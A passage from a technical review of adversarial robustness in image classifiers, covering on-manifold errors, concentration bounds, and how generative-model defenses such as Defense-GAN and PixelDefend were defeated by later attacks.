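A conference reviewer of Fawzi and colleagues' paper objected that if a smooth generator can produce the faces of two real people, it can also produce faces in between, which nobody could assign to either person. The reviewer argued that real photographs contain no such faces, so vulnerability near them has little to do with how neural networks fail on real data. The objection seems right for classes with a clear gap between them, but less so where natural classes blend into each other.

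The paper's experiments also leave most of the vulnerability of real networks unexplained. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees that a quarter of the images change label within 10% of the typical image length. This bound is about twelve times the distance measured along the manifold for the adversarially trained network, which was 0.83%. Some of the difference comes from the smoothness assumption, which overstates how much images can change. But even between latent codes, where that assumption plays no role, the bound was more than four times the measured distance.

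Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, remove the in-between images by giving each class its own generator. They also count only true errors, as in the spheres theorem. Suppose f mislabels a share q of the images of a class, and the generator for that class has smoothness constant L. Then, apart from a small correction, the share of images with an on-manifold error within ε is at least

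Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/L).

With q = 5% and ε = L, this is about 26%, so no such classifier can correctly label more than roughly three quarters of the images under attack.

Zhang and colleagues measured L for a generator of MNIST digits and for a generator of ten classes of photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. On the photographs, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the theorem limited accuracy under attack to 82%, while the best robustly trained network reached 49%. Their method tends to underestimate L, which makes the computed limit too strict, so the real gap may be larger. When they searched only for errors on the learned manifold, accuracy was much higher than under ordinary attacks and closer to the theoretical limit. This suggests that most of the extra vulnerability came from changes that leave the manifold, although the search is difficult and may have missed some on-manifold errors.

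### How much applies to natural images

With any data, as with the spheres, a classifier can pass millions of random tests and still make errors on the manifold, because random tests measure how common errors are, not how far they are from a given point. The stronger claim, that even a tiny error rate puts errors close to almost every point, depends on the shape of the data. Gilmer and colleagues find it plausible for normally distributed data that vary widely in many directions, but for natural images it is a conjecture.

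Their own test on MNIST counts against a strong version of it. To find a set that contains 1% of the digits but is far from the rest, they took the digits that lie furthest along the direction in which the data vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, while for an adversarially trained network with twice that error rate it was about 5.0. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere, so a classifier can keep its errors far away. These distances allow changes that leave the manifold, so on-manifold errors in the same sets cannot be closer.

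The spheres theorem generalises to any concentrated data, meaning data in which every set containing more than a negligible share of the data is close to nearly all the data. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated the concentration of real image datasets from samples and found that it allows much more robustness than the best networks of the time had. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found that concentration permits an accuracy under attack of over 93%, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%.

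These estimates show that a well-placed error set could exist, but nobody has shown how to train a classifier that has one. The estimates also don't use the labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for finding the real limit on robustness, because a classifier's errors do not occur at arbitrary inputs.

Other theorems concern data that fill the space of possible images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that most images have a nearby image with a different label if no class is too tightly packed into a small part of that space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed into a very small volume. Real classes seem to meet this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each class in three image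 collections and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With volumes this small, the 2018 theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist. A robust classifier also needs the classes to be well separated, which the researchers could not check.

The same study nevertheless found that attacks get easier at higher resolution. For an adversarially trained network that classified photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images was about thirty times smaller at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. We would expect this trend from the sphere results, but these attacks could leave the manifold, so the trend is weak evidence about on-manifold errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

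## Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and what errors remain on it?

Ordinary attacks can leave the manifold, but limiting the size of the pixel changes does not require them to. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) measured whether they do, then searched for errors on the manifold.

They built a dataset called FONTS so that the manifold of its images would be known. It contains 28-by-28-pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Each image is determined by its letter, its typeface and six numbers that describe the transformation. The program that draws the images is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients with respect to the six numbers. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold is the set of images that the allowed transformations produce.

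They also used three sets of real images: handwritten digits from EMNIST (a larger version of MNIST), clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and portraits from CelebA, which the networks classified as male or female.

### How far ordinary attacks move from the manifold

Stutz and colleagues attacked small convolutional networks with PGD, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For FONTS, they then projected each adversarial image x̃ onto the manifold. They used the same kind of search as invert-and-classify, with the drawing program as the generator and the original letter and typeface held fixed. The distance from x̃ to the manifold is ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂, where π(x̃) is the projection.

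The projection π(x̃) was almost always the original test image, or very close to it. The distance from x̃ to the manifold was therefore nearly the full length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. EMNIST has no drawing program, so the manifold around each test image was approximated by a flat space, using the directions from that image to 50 near neighbours, and the result was the same.

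This is the best case for projection, because it undoes the attack completely. However, the test held the correct letter fixed. A real defense has to search all ten letters, and the nearest image may show the wrong one.

The right angle is also less surprising than it seems, because random noise leaves the manifold at almost a right angle too. The six transformation numbers give only six directions along the manifold in a space of 784 dimensions, so on average less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along them. The measurement shows that ordinary attacks do not follow the manifold, but not that they favour perpendicular directions more than noise does.

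Stutz and colleagues give a separate argument for why gradient attacks would leave the manifold. A well-trained network has a loss near zero almost everywhere on the manifold. If moving along the manifold does not change the loss, the gradient has no component in that direction, so it points straight off the manifold. The argument assumes that the loss is constant near the image, which is false close to an on-manifold error, where the loss has to rise. It explains why ordinary attacks rarely find on-manifold errors, but does not establish how many there are.

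### Searching along the manifold

To search for these errors, Stutz and colleagues first define them. An image x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′,

where p is the true distribution of the data. In other words, the classifier is wrong and y is still the most probable label.

For the real images, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, which is a variational autoencoder that also trains against a discriminator. Its encoder (enc) and decoder (dec) use latent codes of ten numbers. The attacker starts from z = enc(x) and looks for a change ζ to the code that maximises the classifier's loss L:

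max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

They set η = 0.3 and kept every entry of the new code between −2 and 2, where most codes lie. Each decoder learned from images of a single class, so they assume its output keeps the label. On FONTS, they could also run the attack through the true drawing program.

The attack found errors, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. It changed the pixels more than the ordinary pixel attack did, but its changes were recognisable, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar, while the pixel attack's changes looked like random noise. Some of the images, including a misshapen A and most of the portraits, were not really on the data manifold.

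The success rates, which are the share of correctly classified test images that an attack turned into errors, appear only as plots. The pixel attack often succeeded on 80% or more of the digits and the clothing. In one set of plots in Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, the on-manifold attack has an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 in the latent space. Judging by the scales, its success rates reach only about 3% on the digits and 10% on the clothing, while the networks' ordinary test errors range up to about 6% and 20%. Another on-manifold attack, which penalised large changes to the latent code but set no fixed limit on them, succeeded roughly 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate seems to depend heavily on how far the attacker may move the code.

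### Are these errors ordinary generalisation errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data from the training distribution. An on-manifold adversarial example has nonzero probability under the data distribution, so it could have appeared in the test set.

They tested this by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell along with the test error. The two were closely related on FONTS and the digits, but less so on the clothing images, where they think the generated images were too unlike real errors. More data barely changed the success rate of the pixel attack. This fits the worked example in the plane, where the misplaced boundary on the manifold and the tilt of the boundary off it were separate faults.

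If on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy on ordinary test images. On-manifold adversarial training looks for the classifier weights w that minimise

Σₙ max L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η in each maximum.

At each step, it finds a difficult version of each training image nearby on the manifold and trains the network on that version.

On FONTS this lowered the test error considerably, especially with few training images, and it still worked when a VAE-GAN replaced the true drawing program. The benefit was smaller on digits and faded on clothing and portraits, where the generators were worse. For digits and clothing, Stutz and colleagues recovered the benefit without a generator by searching for the hardest shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of each image, which worked better than choosing the transformations at random.

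This training helps only if the labels are right. When a single VAE-GAN covered all the classes, training on its images gave a slightly higher test error than normal training, even with a smaller η of 0.1. Some of the generated images had crossed into another class but kept their old label.

Unlike on-manifold training, ordinary adversarial training made the networks more robust to pixel attacks, but it also made them less accurate. On FONTS, it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network also having to learn noise patterns unrelated to the letters.

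The results support the view that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, but they do not show that high test accuracy makes these errors hard to reach. On the concentric spheres, errors remained easy to reach despite high test accuracy. FONTS has only six continuous directions along the manifold, compared with 499 on the spheres, so rare errors are less likely to be close to almost every image.

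If on-manifold errors come from gaps in the data, different networks trained on the same data should also share many of them. Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) report some evidence for this in *OMG-ATTACK*. They trained an attack to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones, and it was more successful than earlier attacks at fooling networks it had not been trained against. But when Stutz and colleagues attacked one network with images made for another, success rates fell sharply both on and off the manifold, so many of the errors seem to be specific to one network.

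### A classifier with 66 million training images

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, examined which errors remain on the manifold when training data are almost unlimited. Their networks classify 60-by-60-pixel images of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. In the SineNet version of the task, each curve is a sum of 300 sine waves, and a latent code of 1,200 numbers sets their sizes, frequencies and phases. A program computes the true label from the curve, so the researchers could recompute it after every attack instead of assuming it was unchanged.

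They trained a standard image network, ResNet-34, on 66,355,200 different images. It labelled 98.75% of new images correctly, compared with 89.35% for the same network trained on about 33,000. They then attacked it in two ways:

- A barely visible pixel attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, cut the accuracy to 12.86%.
- The best of nine attacks on the latent code, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.075, cut it only to 94.8%.

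Restricting the search to the manifold removed over 90% of the attack's effect. At double the resolution, the best latent attack lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, from 99.59% to 98.62%.

Kindermans and Staats also estimated how close each image was to the true class boundary by moving its code until the true label changed. They chose the direction using a second network, trained on a different family of curves, so that the tested network's errors would not distort the estimate. Of the images that the tested network got wrong without any attack, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all test images. Errors from the latent attack were also closer to the boundary than typical images, though not as close as the ordinary errors. The pixel attack worked on images at any distance.

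They call most of the remaining on-manifold errors excusable, because these curves look ambiguous to people too. The pattern makes sense if ordinary errors mostly lie close to the true boundary, since a short move along the manifold can then reach an error only from an image already near that boundary. A few errors were further from the boundary and are harder to excuse.

The 94.8% figure is an upper limit on the network's robustness. Accuracy rose again when the attack had a larger budget, which could not happen with a perfect attack, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. With larger budgets, the attack often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. It must have missed errors close to the starting image and may have missed others further away.

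In another test, Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes the images the pixel attack produces. Accuracy under that attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly close to the true boundary. This is good evidence that the network failed because it had not learned to label points off the original manifold. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to work as well for larger images. At double the resolution, an attack of the same strength per pixel cut the accuracy of a noise-trained network to 88.52%.

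They conclude that the idea behind PixelDefend and Defense-GAN is sound, and that the difficulty is learning the manifold accurately. That seems right for this task, where the labels are exact and the classifier is nearly perfect.

### Higher attack rates on an approximated manifold

By contrast, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, approximated the manifold in two ways and concluded that attacks on it succeed more often than attacks off it.

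One was a latent attack like that of Stutz and colleagues. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes), the generator was a variational autoencoder that receives the class label along with the code. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the generator was StyleGAN, a more powerful GAN. The table gives each network's accuracy without an attack, under a PGD attack on the pixels, and under a PGD attack on the latent code.

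| Images | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 67.3% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 50.9% | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
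| ImageNet | adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Against networks with standard training, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on the two CIFAR sets. It was much stronger against every adversarially trained network, but those networks had trained against the pixel attack, not the latent one.

When Xiao and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the latent attack, it kept 96.8% accuracy under that attack but only 2.1% under the pixel attack. A network trained on both attacks had about 96% accuracy under each. As in the FONTS experiments, training on on-manifold examples did not make the network robust to off-manifold ones. The effect on ordinary accuracy depended on the generator. Latent training raised it from 74.7% to 78.1% on ImageNet but lowered it from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10.

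Their other approximation restricts the attacker to either the directions in which the training images of each class vary most or those in which they vary least. This comparison is fairer because both attacks have the same ℓ2 budget in pixel space. On CIFAR-10, an attack along the 500 most variable directions left a standard network with 12% accuracy, an attack along the 500 least variable left it with 22%, and an attack in all 3,072 directions left it with 5%. With 1,000 directions, an adversarially trained network had 58.7% accuracy under one attack and 66.4% under the other. The paper's text gives 58.7% for the least variable directions, but its heading and conclusion are consistent only with the opposite assignment.

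They explain the weakness of adversarial training with a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny step that way makes the loss infinite. Ordinary attacks therefore concentrate on such directions, and adversarial training prepares the network only for steps along them. The loss in this model is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a point is, so a large loss does not mean that a classifier would mislabel the point.

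### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the limits researchers set on the size of an attack. Changes to a latent code and changes to pixels have no common unit, so any comparison of their success rates depends on the limit chosen for each. Stutz and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both attacked handwritten digits through codes of ten numbers, whose entries roughly follow a standard normal distribution. The limit was 0.3 in the study that found few on-manifold errors and 1 in the study that found many. The best SineNet attack moved a code of 900 normally distributed entries by only 0.075, although such a code typically has a length of about 30.

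Larger moves also make the labels less certain. Xiao and colleagues rely on the generator to preserve the label, but a decoder given the label 4 can still draw something people read as a 9. In the SineNet study, the true label changed more often as the latent budget grew. The study recomputed the labels; otherwise, it would have counted some of those changes as successful attacks.

The approximated manifolds were also very different from the data manifold. Xiao and colleagues report that even small changes to a code gave blurred images on CIFAR-10, and a network may misclassify a photograph just because it is blurred. Their results do not include accuracy on reconstructed images without an attack, so the number of errors caused by the blur is unknown. The 500 most variable directions are a loose approximation too. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore,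 Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class have only about 20 dimensions, so most combinations of the 500 directions would leave the manifold.

Finally, the standard CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 8.2% of clean test images, while the SineNet network mislabelled 1.25%. If on-manifold robustness improves with test accuracy, as it did on FONTS, the SineNet network should be harder to attack on the manifold even with matching budgets and a perfect generator.

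### Indirect evidence from current vision models

Nobody appears to have measured what share of current vision models' adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. Several 2026 studies measure related quantities, and most of their evidence suggests that the examples lie off the manifold.

Salvatore and colleagues estimated the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, changed the image until the network was at least 90% confident in the class, and repeated this many times. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. The figure was over 130,000 of 150,528 for a standard ImageNet network and similar for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a picture of a dog is probably close to it, and the shortest path from the picture to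 the region almost certainly leaves the manifold.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but even the most robust network's regions had far more dimensions than natural images do. Because the search starts from noise, its results mostly describe regions far from natural images, and they cannot be used to count the errors among natural images.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found, for each one, 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. They did not measure distance to the manifold, but the estimate that it has 20 dimensions gives a rough limit on how much these directions can lie along it. If the manifold is nearly flat around an image, at most 20/50, or 40%, of their squared length can lie along it on average. The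 true share could be much smaller, although the limit would rise if the manifold has more than 20 dimensions.

*GeoDetect* (2026) compares CLIP's embeddings of clean and attacked photographs. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model computes from an image. The attacked embeddings vary more in directions that clean ones rarely use. This agrees with the off-manifold hypothesis, but an unusual embedding does not prove that the image is unnatural, because a natural image that the model encodes incorrectly could also produce one.

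## How was Defense-GAN defeated?

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on MNIST with four classifiers and three attacks. Without a defense, the classifiers labelled between 1.7% and 33.1% of the attacked digits correctly. With Defense-GAN in front of them, they labelled between 91.6% and 98.9% correctly. The 91.6% came from a classifier that reached only 96.2% on clean digits. Adversarial training scored between 1.0% and 90.7% on the same tests, so Defense-GAN looked stronger and more dependable.

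Samangouei and colleagues credited part of this to the length of the search. Against a one-step attack, one classifier's accuracy rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200, and they argued that more steps make the gradient harder to compute. But a longer search also makes better copies of clean digits, which would raise accuracy even if the attacker could easily compute the gradient.

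### An attack on the ideal version

Athalye and colleagues evaluated Defense-GAN twice. In the first evaluation, they assumed that the projection was perfect. A perfect projection returns every generated image G(z) unchanged, so an attacker who submits only generated images can ignore the projection and search the latent codes directly. For a test image x, they minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)).

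The first term keeps the generated image close to x. The second is a loss that falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong label, and the constant c sets its weight. The search starts from the code whose image is closest to the digit x and moves along the learned manifold from there. Each adversarial example took 50,000 steps of gradient descent, which ran in under a minute.

The gradients don't vanish, because the attacker differentiates through G only once. The chain rule gives the gradient of the second term as

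J(z)ᵀ · ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. There is one such matrix, compared with the long product that comes from unrolling the defense's own search. Athalye and colleagues call this trick reparameterisation. It works against any purifier g for which the attacker can find a differentiable function h with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. For a perfect invert-and-classify defense, h is simply the generator.

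The attack succeeded on every image, against a classifier with 99.3% accuracy on clean digits. The mean distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the same classifier without a defense. By this measure, even a perfect projection would have made the classifier only about one and a half times as hard to fool, far less than the tenfold gain in the worked example in the plane. The true gain may be smaller, because part of the 0.0027 comes from the generator's error in copying x, and a real attacker could also submit images outside the range of G.

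Athalye and colleagues calculate these distortions by dividing the ℓ2 distortion of the whole image by its 784 pixels, and they give 0.0019 as 1.45 before the division. On that scale, 0.0027 is about 2.1, and the limit of 0.0051 in the later tests is 4.0. It is unclear whether these are distances or squared distances. If 0.0051 is a mean squared error per pixel, it allows a Euclidean distance of 2.0. The attack's objective uses a squared distance, which supports this reading. But Jalal and colleagues, who adopted the same limit, write it in several formulas as an unsquared distance divided by 784, which allows a distance of 4.0. On either reading, the limit is well below 8.4, the ℓ2 distance that the one-step attack in the original tests could cover.

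### Why the same images failed against the real defense

When Athalye and colleagues gave these images to the real Defense-GAN, the attack failed. The defense does not have access to the attacker's code z. Its search starts from random codes, stops after a fixed number of steps and returns a different code, so the classifier receives a slightly different image from the one the attacker made. The search moves the attacked image to another point on the learned manifold, because every output of Defense-GAN is an image that G can produce, although Athalye and colleagues describe the search as moving the image off the generator's manifold.

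The form of the attack probably made this worse. An attack that minimises distortion tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the right one, so a small shift in any of several directions restores the right label. The search would have been much less likely to undo the error by accident if the image had been deep inside the error set, surrounded by other mislabelled images.

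The first evaluation showed that the learned manifold contained misclassified images close to nearly every test digit, but the real defense still classified the attacked images correctly. This protection, which might have reassured a defender, came from the defense failing to do what its designers had built it to do.

### BPDA against the real search

In the second evaluation, Athalye and colleagues attacked the actual defense. They used BPDA, treating the search as the identity function when computing gradients, and penalised ℓ2 distortion. The attack reduced accuracy to 55%, with a normalised distortion of at most 0.0051 for the successful attacks.

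The same method, BPDA, was far more effective against PixelDefend. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), it reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%. The classifier behind the defense was an ordinary one with 95% accuracy on clean images. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

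The difference between 9% and 55% probably arises because the identity approximates PixelDefend better than it approximates Defense-GAN. PixelDefend can change each colour value by at most a small fixed amount, so its output stays near its input. Defense-GAN has no such limit. Even if its search were exact, the identity would poorly approximate how its output changes with its input. Near a smooth manifold, projection keeps the part of a small change that runs along the manifold and removes the perpendicular part, while the identity keeps both. A BPDA attacker therefore uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the defense removes.

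Later work supports the suspicion that BPDA was too weak a test. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) presents an attack that accounts for the search without unrolling all of it. The attack runs the search to its final code, takes five gradient ascent steps away from that code, and then differentiates through only the five descent steps back. Because the descent starts close to the final code, five steps are usually enough to capture how that code depends on the image.

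Chen and colleagues compared BPDA with their own attack on a version of Defense-GAN that distinguishes 3s from 5s, with pixel values from −1 to 1. When the generator had 8-dimensional latent codes, BPDA needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 11.6 and their attack needed 5.8. With 32-dimensional codes, the figures were 7.1 and 5.6. BPDA improves as the generator gets better at copying its input because it computes gradients as if the projection were the identity function. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA worked as well as it did in 2018 only because the generator used then was powerful, with 128-dimensional codes.

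In 2018, however, 55% was the best result anyone had. Athalye and colleagues had completely broken six other defenses in the same study. In the slides for their conference talk, they wrote that they had broken Defense-GAN "only partially" and offered it to the audience as a challenge.

### Searching for pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues answered the challenge in 2019 with the overpowered attack. They start from a successful attack on invert-and-classify and derive what it implies about the learned manifold.

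Let x be a natural image and x′ an attacked version at most ε away. The defense accepts an input only if the generated image it finds is within η of that input. Suppose that it accepts both images and that its search returns the code z for x and the code z′ for x′. The triangle inequality gives

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε.

Every successful attack therefore implies that G can produce two images, at most 2η + ε apart, to which the classifier gives different labels. An attacker can look for such pairs directly, by choosing z and z′ to

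maximise L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε,

where L measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ. In practice, Jalal and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. They alternate between moving the codes to increase the difference and adjusting the weight, which grows while the two images are too far apart.

This bound uses only the rejection threshold, so it holds regardless of the quality of the search. The bound of 2ε + η for perfect projection relied on the defense finding the nearest point of the manifold. If the largest possible L is small, no attack within the budget can change the answer much, whatever codes gradient descent returns. Without the rejection step, the defender has to assume that the search always gets within η.

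However, a pair with very different outputs does not prove that an attack exists, because neither image has to be close to a natural one, and a real attacker cannot choose which codes the defense will find. That is why Jalal and colleagues call the attacker overpowered. The bound also becomes loose when the generator is poor. With ε = 1.5, the two images may be 2.5 apart if η = 0.5, but 5.5 apart if η = 2, which is far enough that they may really show different things.

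Jalal and colleagues tried the pair search on CelebA portraits, using a classifier that labels them male or female. They aimed for an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value between the two images in a pair, or a typical difference of about 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs met a somewhat looser limit, and in 57% of those the classifier labelled the two images differently.

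Some of these pairs are weak evidence of on-manifold adversarial examples. The two images often differed in ways related to the label, such as a trace of facial hair or wider eyes. In the first version of the paper, from December 2017, Jalal and colleagues add that people often could not tell which class the faces belonged to. A face that people cannot classify has no clear true label, so the network's prediction cannot be clearly wrong. The pairs do show that the network classified faces with near certainty when its confidence should have been low, and that a tiny change flipped its confident prediction.

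None of the pairs fooled the complete defense, again because the search returned slightly different codes. Jalal and colleagues had already noticed this in 2017, when they were still proposing invert-and-classify as a defense. They found it interesting but declined to base the defense's security on the noise from an inexact search. In the 2019 version, they write that the attack cuts the accuracy of invert-and-classify to 0%, which is hard to reconcile with the failed pairs unless the figure is for a search that returns the attacker's own codes.

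### From pairs to a given test image

To break Defense-GAN on the usual terms, an attacker has to start from a test image that somebody else has chosen. Jalal and colleagues therefore replaced one member of the pair with the test image x and searched for a single code. They also had to make the result hold up when the defense recovers a slightly different code. Their objective is to choose z to

maximise the average of L(f(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y) over random τ,

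with the normalised distortion between G(z) and x at most 0.0051. Here y is the true label and L is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for y. The vector τ is Gaussian noise. Dividing it by its own length leaves only a random direction, so the noise always has length σ.

The attack runs as follows:

1. Find the code whose image is closest to x, and start there.
2. Draw 100 noise vectors, add each to the generated image, and average the classifier's loss over the results.
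3. Move the code in the direction that raises this average, with a penalty if the image has strayed too far from x.
4. Repeat from step 2, do the whole run several times, and keep the code with the highest average loss.
5. Submit the generated image, without noise, to the real Defense-GAN.

This is expectation over transformation, the technique for attacking randomised defenses, except that the attacker never runs the defense's search during the optimisation. Noise represents the error that the search will make. As in the first evaluation by Athalye and colleagues, the gradient passes through G once, so it does not vanish.

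Random noise is a crude stand-in for the search's errors because it changes all 784 pixels independently and moves the image off the manifold, whereas the search's errors move it along the manifold. Noise of length 0.5 also shifts an image by only about 0.02 in any particular direction. But averaging over the noise still favours images whose neighbours the classifier also gets wrong, which pushes the attack away from the boundary and into the error set.

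A second change also favors the attack. The first evaluation minimized the distortion needed to change the label, while Jalal and colleagues maximized the loss within a distortion budget of 0.0051, nearly twice the first evaluation's mean distortion. Their results don't separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the noise, so the noise may have contributed less than they say.

The attack fooled Defense-GAN on 97% of the 10,000 MNIST test images with σ = 0.5 and the defense settings that Athalye and colleagues had used. The original settings were harder to attack because the search had only 200 steps, which gives noticeably different reconstructions from one run to the next. Jalal and colleagues therefore tried six larger values of σ, from 1 to 3.5, and chose the best for each image.

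| Attack | Search steps and restarts in the defense | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Three early attacks, Samangouei and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 91.6% to 98.9% |
| BPDA, Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | 55% |
| Latent attack with noise, Jalal and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | 3% |
| Latent attack with noise, Jalal and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 5% |

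The comparison between 55% and 3% seems fair, because the later attack had at most the same distortion budget as the earlier one. Jalal and colleagues say they took the earlier attack's average distortion, 0.0051, as their maximum, and Athalye and colleagues describe the same figure as a maximum. The 5% is a little less certain, because choosing among six values of σ gives the attacker several attempts at a defense whose answers vary from run to run, and some of the successes might not repeat.

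### What the inaccurate search had contributed

Accuracy fell by 52 percentage points between the second and third rows of the table, although the search settings and distortion limit stayed the same. The first evaluation had already shown that there were errors on the learned manifold. The inaccurate search had only moved attacked images away from the shallowest of these errors, and an attacker who aimed further inside the error set no longer needed to know exactly where the search would end.

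Of the two sets of defense settings, the one with the more thorough search comes closer to true projection, but an attack with a single small value of σ defeated it. To defeat the rougher search, the attacker had to allow for more noise. If projection itself provided the protection, we would expect the more accurate search to be harder to attack. A defender could make the search rougher still, but a poor search also ruins clean images, as the tests with a single random start showed.

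In *Invert and Defend* (2019), Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, two of whom had helped design Defense-GAN, reported that attacks did much less damage to it. It kept 79% accuracy on MNIST under BPDA and 92% under a reparameterised attack. Athalye and colleagues had optimised the latent code itself, but Lin and colleagues used a trained encoder to guess the code for an image and then followed the gradient through the encoder and the generator. The resulting images still left the undefended classifier with 72% accuracy, so the attack was weak and the 92% figure is little evidence of the defense's strength. They did not try the attack by Jalal and colleagues.

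When they attacked the classifier alone, the changes fell mostly on the empty background around the digit. They also used BPDA to attack a whole defended system, their own variant of Defense-GAN that starts the search from the encoder's guess. There, the changes had to erase parts of the strokes. Projection had evidently made meaningless background changes ineffective, so the attacker had to change the digit itself.

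Each successful attack on Defense-GAN produces an error on the learned manifold, since the classifier only receives images that G can produce. The error is not necessarily on the data manifold. Chen and colleagues found that many of the images the defense's search returned for their attacked inputs were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. In those cases, the error is due at least as much to the generator as to the classifier. The break of PixelDefend is even harder to interpret this way, because its greedy search leaves attacked images less probable than clean ones, so some of the images that fooled the classifier may never have returned to the manifold.

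Projection gave some protection, even though accuracy was only 3% at one distortion limit. Fooling Defense-GAN took more distortion than fooling the undefended classifier, even in the evaluation that assumed a perfect search. On two-class tasks, Chen and colleagues found that Defense-GAN gave protection comparable to adversarial training against an attack stronger than BPDA.

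## What goes wrong when the learned manifold differs from the true one?

A projection-based defense would still leave on-manifold errors even if its generator were perfect. In practice, the learned manifold never matches the data manifold exactly, which adds further weaknesses.

When the generator cannot produce a natural image, projection distorts it, so the classifier gets some clean images wrong even without an attack. The images it still gets right may also become easier to attack, because the 2ε bound on the distance between the original and the projected adversarial image grows by the original's distance from the learned manifold.

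The generator may also produce images that belong to no class. If projection ends at one of them, the input to f is unlike its training data, and the label it outputs is close to arbitrary. An attacker can target such images even when f makes no errors on the data manifold.

The search for the nearest point on the learned manifold may also stop somewhere else. An attacker who can steer the search can make it end in another class, but an unpredictable search can also hinder the attacker, as Defense-GAN's did for a while.

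*Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) makes a similar division for generated video, distinguishing the distributions of real videos, training videos, the model's output under ideal sampling, and its output with a practical sampler.

### Two moons joined by a bridge

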